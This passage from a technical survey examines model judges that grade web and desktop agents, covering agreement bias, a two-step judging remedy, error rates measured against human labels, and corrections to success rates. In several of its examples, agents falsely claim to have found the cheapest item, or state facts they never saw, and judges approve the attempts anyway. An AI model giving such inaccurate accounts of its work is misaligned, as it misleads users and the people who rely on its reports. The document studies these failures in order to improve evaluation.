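In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) study the lenient pattern in detail. They call it agreement bias, the tendency of models that read both text and images to approve the behavior they are judging, even when it is flawed.

The researchers collected about 1,300 attempts from VisualWebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The web agent succeeded in 47% of its tasks and the desktop agent in 22%. Each judge received the full sequence of screenshots and actions, but not the agent's reasoning, and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". Only "success" counted as a pass. The researchers used the benchmarks' scripted checks as ground truth, after fixing errors in VisualWebArena's checks.

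All 14 model configurations were too lenient. Their false positive rates ranged from 22% for GPT-5 to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, while their false negative rates ranged from 4% to 20%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be stricter, but GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of the eleven forbidden changes in Im's test when it didn't have the policy document.

In one attempt, the user wanted the cheapest red blanket. The agent searched for "red blanket", put the first result in the cart and reported that it was the cheapest. A judge using the instructions of Pan and colleagues called this report "misleading" because the agent had never compared prices. It passed the attempt anyway because a red blanket was in the cart.

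Another user asked for the location of an item whose picture included a Black Friday logo. The agent immediately answered "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)" without opening the listing. None of the pages it had seen gave a location, but the judge wrote that the location was "given on the product page". The answer happened to be correct, so the scripted check also passed the attempt, and the study counts the judge's verdict as right. Its figures therefore leave out some unjustified approvals.

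Several standard remedies barely helped. These are results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena:

| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasons step by step, three possible verdicts | 53% | 10% |
| The same, with only "success" and "failure" | 64% | 10% |
| The same as the first, with a majority vote of eight | 52% | 8% |
| The instructions of Pan and colleagues | 47% | 17% |
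| Extended reasoning | 45% | 10% |

Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. When the researchers sampled verdicts repeatedly on failed web attempts, only 48% of the samples were correct. Giving the judge a web search tool didn't help either. The easiest improvement was the "partial success" option, which the judge can choose when an attempt looks nearly right. Scales with more than three levels didn't improve the results further.

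The bias also appeared when the agent and the judge came from different model families, so it isn't simply a preference for the judge's own kind of text. Wang and colleagues tested for this preference directly and found no systematic leniency. Their Qwen judges were harsher on failed attempts by a Qwen agent.

The agent's relative strength matters more. As a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 58% of the failed attempts by an agent built on GPT-4o and 72% of those by a more successful agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A better agent's failures look more like successes, so a developer who improves the agent but keeps the old judge may find that the judge passes a larger share of failed attempts.

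Short attempts were also harder to judge than long ones. On OSWorld, three models caught an average of 41% of failures that took at most ten steps and 89% of those that took more than 30. An agent that is still working after 30 steps has often gone visibly off course. These results seem to conflict with the decline that Xue and colleagues found on long attempts, but their study used different judges and agents, and two of those judges could miss early screenshots.

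### Describing the task before judging it

The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose splits the judgment into two model calls.

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, and describes how people typically accomplish such tasks on the web. It hasn't yet seen what the agent did.
2. The model receives the full attempt along with its own description, and gives a verdict. The prompt warns that the description may contain irrelevant information and tells the model to use it selectively.

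One task was to buy the cheapest deodorant in a certain category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched for "deodorant killer" and put the first result in the cart. The ordinary judge marked this as a success. In the two-step version, the model first wrote that doing the task would involve sorting the results by price and checking the packaging. It then found that the agent had done neither and changed the verdict to "partial success".

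The method reduced false positives for every model tested. Over both benchmarks, the rates for five of them were:

| Model | False positives, ordinary | False positives, two-step | False negatives, ordinary | False negatives, two-step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 30% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
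| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

Accuracy rose by 4 to 14 points across the 14 configurations. On VisualWebArena, the method cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's false positive rate from 53% to 29% and raised its false negative rate from 10% to 16%. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed, the judge then passes about 14 fewer failed attempts and rejects two or three more successful ones.

Some of those extra rejections are debatable. In one task, an agent searched for a canvas print with grapes, bought the first result for $6.99, and passed the scripted check. The two-step judge failed it because nothing showed that the print was the cheapest in the category. The study counts this as a false negative, although many users would want the same proof.

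The two-step method makes the judge both stricter and better at telling successes from failures. Strictness alone would not improve its ability to tell them apart. The researchers judged each web attempt eight times and used the share of favourable verdicts as its score. With ties counted as half, a random success scored higher than a random failure 73% of the time under the ordinary judge and 83% of the time under the two-step judge.

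The judge has to write the description in one call and give the verdict in another. Asking for both in a single prompt lowered the false positive rate on VisualWebArena only from 53% to 51%, while using two calls with otherwise unchanged prompts lowered it to 33%. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model that can already see the attempt tends to describe the task in a way that fits what the agent did. Rosset and colleagues separated writing the rubric from scoring for the same reason.

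The remedy doesn't help when the model misreads an image. In one web task, the two-step judge noticed that the agent had stopped without submitting a required comment, but missed that the agent had miscounted the red keys in a picture and had commented in the wrong place. Judges also make mistakes when the evidence is incomplete. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a judge with scripted checks on 120 desktop tasks. The scripts matched people's verdicts on 113 tasks, while the judge matched them on 95, partly because the judge might see only part of a terminal window and have to guess the rest.

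### When a stricter judge does harm

Andrade and colleagues also let the judge supervise a web agent while it worked. Each time the agent tried to stop, the judge could send it back with feedback. The agent succeeded in 45% of tasks on its own, 46% with the ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge.

The two-step judge wrongly rejected a correct result in 7.4% of tasks. The agent still succeeded in most of these, and the rejection turned success into failure in only 0.8% of tasks. In one of these failures, the user would have accepted an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest across both states. The agent ran out of steps while trying to get back to the Ohio results.

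Pan and colleagues had found that agents nearly always failed when a judge made them redo a finished task. The results may differ because the agent here continued from the same page instead of starting again. When a judge filters training data or computes a benchmark score, the agent has no chance to recover, so every wrongly rejected attempt counts as an error.

The Ohio case also shows that the remedy carries a risk, because the judge can treat a description of how people usually do a task as a list of requirements. In another task, the judge rejected a correct answer because the agent hadn't searched for the item, then rejected it again because the agent hadn't opened the item's page, although the information was already visible. To prevent this, a developer can have the judge state what the skipped step would have shown and check whether the screenshots show it anyway.

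### Unstated requirements, trivial slips and repeated penalties

A judge that uses a stronger model can be more likely to fail a good attempt than to pass a failed one. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge, the judge's false positive rate on one set of attempts fell from 45% to 10%, but its false negative rate rose from 24% to 44%.

Judges can fail good attempts when the rubric includes requirements the user never stated, as with the Spotify links in the Nashville task. In another task, the user wanted a LinkedIn search for recent computer vision jobs in Seattle and the latest free Stanford course on the subject. An early rubric also gave points for listing each job's requirements, the course's syllabus and a log of the agent's steps. The attempt scored 4 of 12 points under that rubric and 8 of 8 under an improved one that kept to the request.

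Judges can also penalise details that make no difference to the user. An early version of the verifier penalised an agent for not distinguishing an apartment from a rental unit. After reading many such verdicts, the human developer added a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures.

If the criteria depend on each other, the judge may deduct points for the same mistake several times. Suppose a rubric has five criteria worth two points each, and two of the later ones assume that the agent chose the right hotel. If the judge deducts points for a wrong hotel only once, the process score is 8/10, just enough to pass the verifier's threshold. If it also deducts points for the two later criteria, the score is 4/10. The outcome label should be failure in both cases.

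Screenshots can also make a judge too strict. In tests by Wang and colleagues, judges that relied on the last screenshot missed successes from earlier in the attempt. Increasing the number of screenshots from one to 48 raised a simple judge's accuracy by 2.4 to 7 points, depending on the model.

### Lessons from an automated prompt search

When Claude Code revised the Universal Verifier's prompts, it mostly looked for ways to reduce this strictness. The goal was to increase the verifier's agreement with people without increasing false positives, which were already close to zero. Claude Code tried ten sets of changes and kept four.

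The first set it kept included a test of whether a reasonable user would find the output useful. Rosset and colleagues found this test more effective than a general instruction to be reasonable about minor issues, perhaps because the judge has to answer a specific question about the result.

They think the most effective single change was giving the judge the rubric score before it decides the outcome. They say a number helps more than extra text in a prompt that is already long. However, the high score of the run that introduced this change later turned out to be partly luck, so the evidence for ranking the change first is weak.

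The prompts had grown to about 1,800 lines, and the judge often didn't apply rules that were already in them. Claude Code changed the required output format so that the judge had to check certain rules by name before giving a verdict. These included rules on things that don't exist, carts with several items, and brief messages at a critical point. According to the paper, this partly solved the problem.

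The size of that effect is unknown because the same set of changes also revised other rules. The search also used the same 140 attempts to choose the changes and to measure them. The reported percentages imply that only 34 of those attempts were process failures, so the search rejected two sets of changes that had each let just two failed attempts pass. A developer can still easily adopt the idea by having the judge answer a short list of named checks before giving its verdict, then testing the new prompt on attempts that weren't used to write it.

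## Measuring a judge against people and correcting its scores

A new prompt or a stronger model can lower one of a judge's error rates and raise the other. To find out whether a change helped, a developer has to compare the judge's verdicts with labels from people. The developer can use the same labels to correct the success rates calculated from the judge's verdicts.

### Designing the comparison

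The developer should draw a random sample of attempts by the agent they want to evaluate, on the kinds of tasks they care about. Two people decide independently whether each attempt succeeded, and a third settles disagreements. All three need the whole record, including the final answer, because people who see only the judge's input can't notice errors caused by information missing from it.

The human raters also need the judge's criteria in writing. If the judge applies the pending-purchase rule and they don't, every purchase left unpaid will look like an error by the judge. A developer who wants to know how far the rule departs from what users want can ask separately whether the purchase went through.

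People should label each attempt before they see the judge's verdict, since a detailed explanation from the judge can sway them. The developer also needs one set of attempts for improving the judge's prompt and a separate set for measuring the result.

The report should then give both error rates for each type of task, which takes more labels than most studies collect. If a judge passes 5 of 50 failed attempts, its measured false positive rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. If it passes 20 of 200, the rate is the same but the interval is about 7% to 15%. Estimating the false negative rate requires successful attempts, and an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time needs about 250 attempts to produce 50 of them. Even a rough estimate for all four types therefore takes about 1,000 labelled attempts.

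### Published agreement figures

These are the main comparisons with people. The error rates in the first two rows follow from other figures in the same studies.

| Judge | Labelled attempts | Agreement | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o judge on AgentRewardBench | 1,106 | 86% | 13% | 17% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) on Online-Mind2Web | 1,800 | 85.7% | 9% | 23% |
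| Fara-7B's three verifiers combined | Not stated | 83.3% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| Universal Verifier, in-house labels | 140 | 81% | 1% | 32% |
| Universal Verifier, outside labels | 106 | 88% | 8% | 31% |

For AgentRewardBench, six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories by four agents on five benchmarks; 1,106 of these are in the test set. The experts saw the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, and resolved disagreements by discussion. A second expert labelled one agent's WebArena attempts and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

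Lù and Kazemnejad report that none of their 12 judges reached 70% precision. The best, GPT-4o with accessibility trees, had 69.8%, so about 30% of the attempts it passed had failed. This figure isn't comparable to WebJudge's 85.7%, which measures agreement with human judgments. The GPT-4o judge agreed with the experts on 86% of attempts. Its precision was lower partly because only 27% of the attempts had succeeded, which left many failures that it could pass by mistake.

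The results for the separate benchmarks show how much the success rate matters:

| Benchmark | Attempts that succeeded | Precision | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebArena | 38% | 70.2% | 24% | 11% |
| VisualWebArena | 29% | 63.0% | 20% | 14% |
| AssistantBench | 7% | 77.8% | 2% | 13% |
| WorkArena | 58% | 94.6% | 7% | 5% |
| WorkArena++ | 15% | 63.0% | 6% | 44% |

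WorkArena and its harder version, WorkArena++, both contain office tasks on the same business software. The judge passed nearly the same share of failed attempts on each, but its precision was 95% on WorkArena and 63% on WorkArena++. Its main fault on WorkArena++ is that it rejects 44% of the successful attempts, though the precision alone would suggest that it is far too lenient.

Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge with o4-mini on the same trajectories and measured a precision of 82.0%, above the 70% mark. This version was also stricter than the experts. On WebArena, for example, it gave the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent a success rate of 33.3%, while the experts gave it 55.1%. Its success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the less precise GPT-4o version. A developer might therefore prefer the o4-mini version for selecting training data and the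 GPT-4o version for estimating success rates.

The experts' labels can be disputed too. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 of the attempts labelled as successes, and 8 of the labels were disputed. In one case, the user wanted an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent had opened one with a phone screenshot.

### One judge, six agents

For Online-Mind2Web, at least two people labelled each of 1,800 attempts (300 by each of six agents), and a third person resolved disagreements. They worked from the task, the actions and the screenshots. WebJudge uses the same evidence, so its agreement with the human labels can't show how often it passes an agent that gave the user a false answer.

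The average of 85.7% conceals large differences between agents. Each agent's agreement rate and its two success rates are enough to work out both error rates:

| Agent | Success rate, people | Success rate, WebJudge | Agreement | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% | 10% | 24% |
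| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% | 10% | 25% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% | 5% | 24% |

WebJudge marked Operator's failed attempts as successful more than three times as often as Browser Use's. Operator was the strongest agent, so this fits Andrade and colleagues' finding that a better agent's failures look more like successes.

The success rate WebJudge gives SeeAct is less than one point from the rate human judges give it, although 44 of WebJudge's 300 verdicts were wrong. WebJudge passed 21 failures and rejected 23 successes, so the errors nearly cancelled out. A close match between success rates is therefore weak evidence that individual verdicts are right.

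### A puzzle in Fara-7B's figures

Awadallah and colleagues don't give a sample size for the agreement figures for Fara-7B's verifiers, and the figures are an odd combination. Agreement of 83.3% means an overall error rate of 16.7%, the same as the false positive rate. Because the overall error rate is an average of the false positive and false negative rates, weighted by the numbers of failures and successes, this match is possible only if at most about 6% of the sampled attempts succeeded.

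The 16.7% may instead be the share of accepted attempts that had failed. The figures would then imply that about 48% of the sample succeeded and that the false positive rate was about 15%. This reading seems more plausible, but the paper doesn't confirm it. The calculations below use the rates as reported, and this reading would change them only slightly.

### No figures for the four types of task

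None of these studies reports agreement separately for transactions, information seeking, site navigation and content modification. AgentRewardBench divides its results by benchmark, and most of its benchmarks mix several of these task types. The closest figures come from studies of a single kind of task, such as Ramesh and colleagues' study of privacy and security settings.

An overall rate can therefore hide a serious weakness. Suppose a judge passes 50% of failed purchases but only 5% of failed attempts at each of the other three task types. If each type has the same number of failures, the overall false positive rate is about 16%, close to what Awadallah and colleagues report. A shopping service that relied on this average would underestimate its judge's false positive rate on purchases by a factor of three. We don't know whether any real judge has this weakness, but the pending-purchase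 rule is a reason to check purchases first.

### Stronger models in older designs

Rosset and colleagues tested whether the Universal Verifier's advantage came simply from its model, GPT-5.2, by putting the same model into two older judges. They also ran their own verifier with other models. On the 140 attempts with in-house labels, the results were:

| Judge | Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Cohen's kappa |
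|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | o3 | 7% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

Like WebVoyager's judge, WebJudge passed fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones when it used GPT-5.2, and its kappa fell. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design.

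The comparison supports this only in part. When all the judges use the same model, the Universal Verifier has the highest kappa. But with GPT-4o it passed 36% of the failed attempts, so its near-zero false positive rate depends on the model as well as the design. Its developers also used these 140 attempts to refine their prompts over dozens of experiments, an advantage the older judges didn't have.

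The 1% is also uncertain because only about 59 of the 140 attempts had failed. A judge with a true false positive rate of 5% would pass at most one of 59 failed attempts about a fifth of the time.

### Labels given before and after seeing the verdict

The 106 attempts with outside labels are a better test because the developers didn't write the labels. The annotators, managed by the company Browserbase, first practised on ten attempts. Two of them then judged each of Fara-7B's attempts on Online-Mind2Web without seeing the verifier's output. Afterwards they saw its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

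The kappa of 0.58 and the false positive rate of 8% use the labels from the later stage, averaged over three runs of the verifier. A separate comparison of the two stages gives these results:

| Measure | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement | 79% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 62% | 35% |

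The percentages imply the following counts:

| | Blind labels | Informed labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| People say success, verifier passes | 11 | 11 |
| People say success, verifier fails | 18 | 6 |
| People say failure, verifier passes | 4 | 4 |
| People say failure, verifier fails | 73 | 85 |

The verifier's verdicts stayed the same, while people's labels changed to agree with them more often. People counted 17 attempts as successes, down from 29. Of the 34 individual judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier, and one moved away from its verdict.

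Before annotators saw the verifier's verdict, they agreed with each other more (kappa 0.57) than with the verifier (0.39). After they saw it, kappa was 0.53 between annotators and 0.58 between annotators and the verifier. Rosset and colleagues compare the 0.58 with both values between annotators and claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but this claim fails on the labels made before annotators saw the verdict.

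The claim does hold for simple agreement, since the verifier matched the blind labels on 79% of attempts and the annotators matched each other on 79.6%. Kappa is lower for the verifier because it marked about 91 of the 106 attempts as failures, which makes agreement by chance more likely. The claim is also reasonable for the process score, where the verifier's kappa was 0.43 against the blind labels and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.36 to 0.45, depending on the method.

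Blind labels can also be wrong. In the Porsche and UPS cases, the annotator had missed a real error and was right to change the label. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the study can't separate the two effects because everyone saw the verifier's actual output. A developer could test for deference by showing some annotators an equally detailed argument for the opposite verdict. If they change their labels just as often, the informed labels mostly reflect the persuasiveness of the explanation.

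Until someone runs such a test, reporting both sets is safest. The verifier rejected between a third and three fifths of the attempts judged successful by people, depending on when people were asked. In both sets, it rarely passed a failed attempt.

### Measuring scripted checks the same way

Scripted checks also need a comparison with human judgments. On AgentRewardBench, the benchmarks' own scripts passed 55.9% of the successful attempts and about 4% of the failed ones, with a precision of 83.8%. The GPT-4o judge was more than three times as likely to pass a failed attempt but less than half as likely to reject a successful one.

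Such errors can change a ranking. On WebArena, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The scripts ranked the Qwen agent higher, 29.5% to 25.6%, and so did the model judge, 52.6% to 50.0%.

In the July 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues, 23 of 150 recorded failures were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of them the agent had succeeded, and in the other 7 the task or its environment was broken. Among the 93 web attempts, 13 failure verdicts were wrong.

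Two language models read every attempt in the audit. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the attempts, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause. Neither group saw the models' answers or the other group's. Kappa between the two groups was 0.59. One group considered 20.2% of the 104 failure verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%, so the result depends somewhat on who labels the attempts.

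The 15.3% is a share of the failure verdicts, not of the real successes, so it isn't a false negative rate. Calculating that rate also requires the number of attempts that passed, which *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports for agents built on GPT-5.5. In the best setting, the script passed 51 of 165 attempts, and reviewers found 12 more successes among the 114 failures. About 11% of the failure verdicts were therefore wrong, but the script had rejected 12 of 63 successes, a false negative rate of 19%.

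Across four settings, the false negative rate ranged from 16% to 25%, and the corrections raised the agents' success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 points. Gan and colleagues accepted differences in wording, harmless extra text and a different order where the user hadn't specified one. Like Dong and colleagues, they reviewed only failures, so they counted every attempt the script passed as a real success.

A model's failure verdicts can be wrong about as often as a script's. Sun and colleagues compared a simple judge with human labels on 1,019 recordings and found that 101 of its 625 failure verdicts (16%) were wrong. When they kept only the failures that their evidence-searching judge confirmed, the share of wrong verdicts fell to 7%, but only 179 verdicts remained.

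### Correcting a success rate

If a developer knows both error rates, they can estimate the true success rate from the one the judge reports. Let t be the true rate. The judge passes a share 1 − FNR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures, so the observed rate is

observed = t × (1 − FNR) + (1 − t) × FPR.

Solving for t gives

t = (observed − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

In the earlier example of 100 attempts, the judge reported a 52% success rate. It accepted 30% of the failed attempts and rejected 15% of the successful ones. The formula gives (0.52 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.15) = 0.22 / 0.55 = 0.40, which matches the true success rate of 40%.

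The arithmetic is easy, but the error rates have to fit the attempts. WebVoyager's judge reported that Fara-7B succeeded on 74.6% of the WebVoyager tasks. Rosset and colleagues measured this judge's error rates on three sets of Fara-7B's attempts, and each pair leads to a different correction:

| Source of the error rates | FPR | FNR | Corrected success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The same WebVoyager attempts, with the Universal Verifier as the reference | 0.60 | 0.01 | 37% |
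| Online-Mind2Web attempts, with informed labels from people | 0.60 | 0.12 | 52% |
| WebTailBench attempts, with in-house labels from people | 0.45 | 0.24 | 95% |

Every row uses the same agent, the same judge and the same model for the judge. Only the tasks and the source of the labels differ, yet the estimates run from 37% to 95%. It therefore isn't safe to correct a score on one dataset with error rates measured on another.

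A judge's error rates don't transfer between agents either. For an agent built on GPT-5 on the same WebVoyager tasks, the judge's false positive rate was 0.72 and its false negative rate was 0.02. Correcting Fara-7B's score of 0.746 with these rates would give a success rate of (0.746 − 0.72) / 0.26, or 10%.

The estimate of 37% uses error rates from the right attempts, but they were measured against another judge, the Universal Verifier, instead of people. Because the rates come from the same attempts they correct, the formula returns the success rate that the verifier gave Fara-7B, 37.9%, apart from rounding. The verifier is strict, so people would probably have passed more of the attempts. If its in-house error rates of 1% and 32% applied here, a second correction would raise the estimate to about 55%, but it would again borrow rates from another dataset.

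Even with suitable rates, the correction is imprecise for a weak judge because the formula divides by a small number. In the row that gives 37%, the denominator is 0.39, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes 2.6 points in the result. If the false positive rate were 0.65 instead of 0.60, the estimate would fall to 28%. The formula can also give a result below 0% or above 100%, which means the error rates don't fit the data.

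It is safer to label attempts from the run being measured. The developer samples some that the judge passed and some that it failed, has people label both groups, and calculates

t = observed × (share of sampled passes that succeeded) + (1 − observed) × (share of sampled failures that succeeded).

For the 100 attempts, this is 0.52 × 34/52 + 0.48 × 6/48 = 0.34 + 0.06 = 0.40. The method needs new labels for each agent but doesn't use error rates measured on other agents.

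With 100 labels from each group in a large run, the estimate for that judge would have a margin of about 6 points either way. Labelling 200 random attempts without a judge would give a margin of about 7 points, so a judge this weak saves little work if the only goal is to estimate one success rate. A more accurate judge would narrow the margin further, and either judge can still be useful for selecting individual attempts.

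### How clean the training data is

When a developer trains an agent on the attempts a judge accepts, the important number is the share of them that truly succeeded. This is the judge's precision, and it depends on the agent's true success rate t:

share truly successful = t × (1 − FNR) / [t × (1 − FNR) + (1 − t) × FPR].

A judge with the error rates reported for Fara-7B's verifiers accepts 81.6% of successes and 16.7% of failures. If half of all attempts succeed, the share of accepted attempts that are successes is 0.408 / (0.408 + 0.0835), or 83%. If a fifth succeed, as might happen on harder tasks, the share is 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.134), or 55%. If the accepted attempts are used for training, nearly half of the examples for those tasks would be failures.

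| Judge | Half of attempts succeed | A fifth succeed |
|---|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o (45% and 24%) | 63% | 30% |
| Fara-7B's verifiers (16.7% and 18.4%) | 83% | 55% |
| Universal Verifier, outside informed labels (8% and 31%) | 90% | 68% |
| Universal Verifier, in-house labels (1% and 32%) | 99% | 94% |

On hard tasks, where most attempts fail, a low false positive rate is worth losing a fair number of successes. If 20 of 100 attempts succeed, Fara-7B's verifiers would accept about 16 of the successes and 13 of the failures. The Universal Verifier, with its in-house error rates, would accept about 14 successes and one failure, so about 94% of the attempts it accepts would be successes. That figure is optimistic, though, since it would drop to 77% if the true false positive rate were 5%.

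These calculations assume that a judge's error rates stay the same on every kind of task, which can't be true for Fara-7B's training data. In the largest group of tasks, which agents created while exploring websites, 46% of attempts finished or ran out of steps. The verifiers accepted 43% of all attempts, or about 93% of those that reached them. A judge that rejects 18.4% of successes could accept at most 81.6%, even if every attempt had succeeded, so the verifiers must have been more lenient on this group than their average suggests.

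For flight bookings without Browserbase, 16% of attempts finished or ran out of steps, and the verifiers accepted 3% of all attempts. They therefore accepted about 19% of the attempts that finished or ran out of steps, barely more than the 16.7% they would accept if every one had failed. This doesn't prove that most of the accepted bookings were bad, because attempts that ran out of steps automatically counted as failures. Awadallah and colleagues would need to have people label a sample of the accepted bookings to find out.
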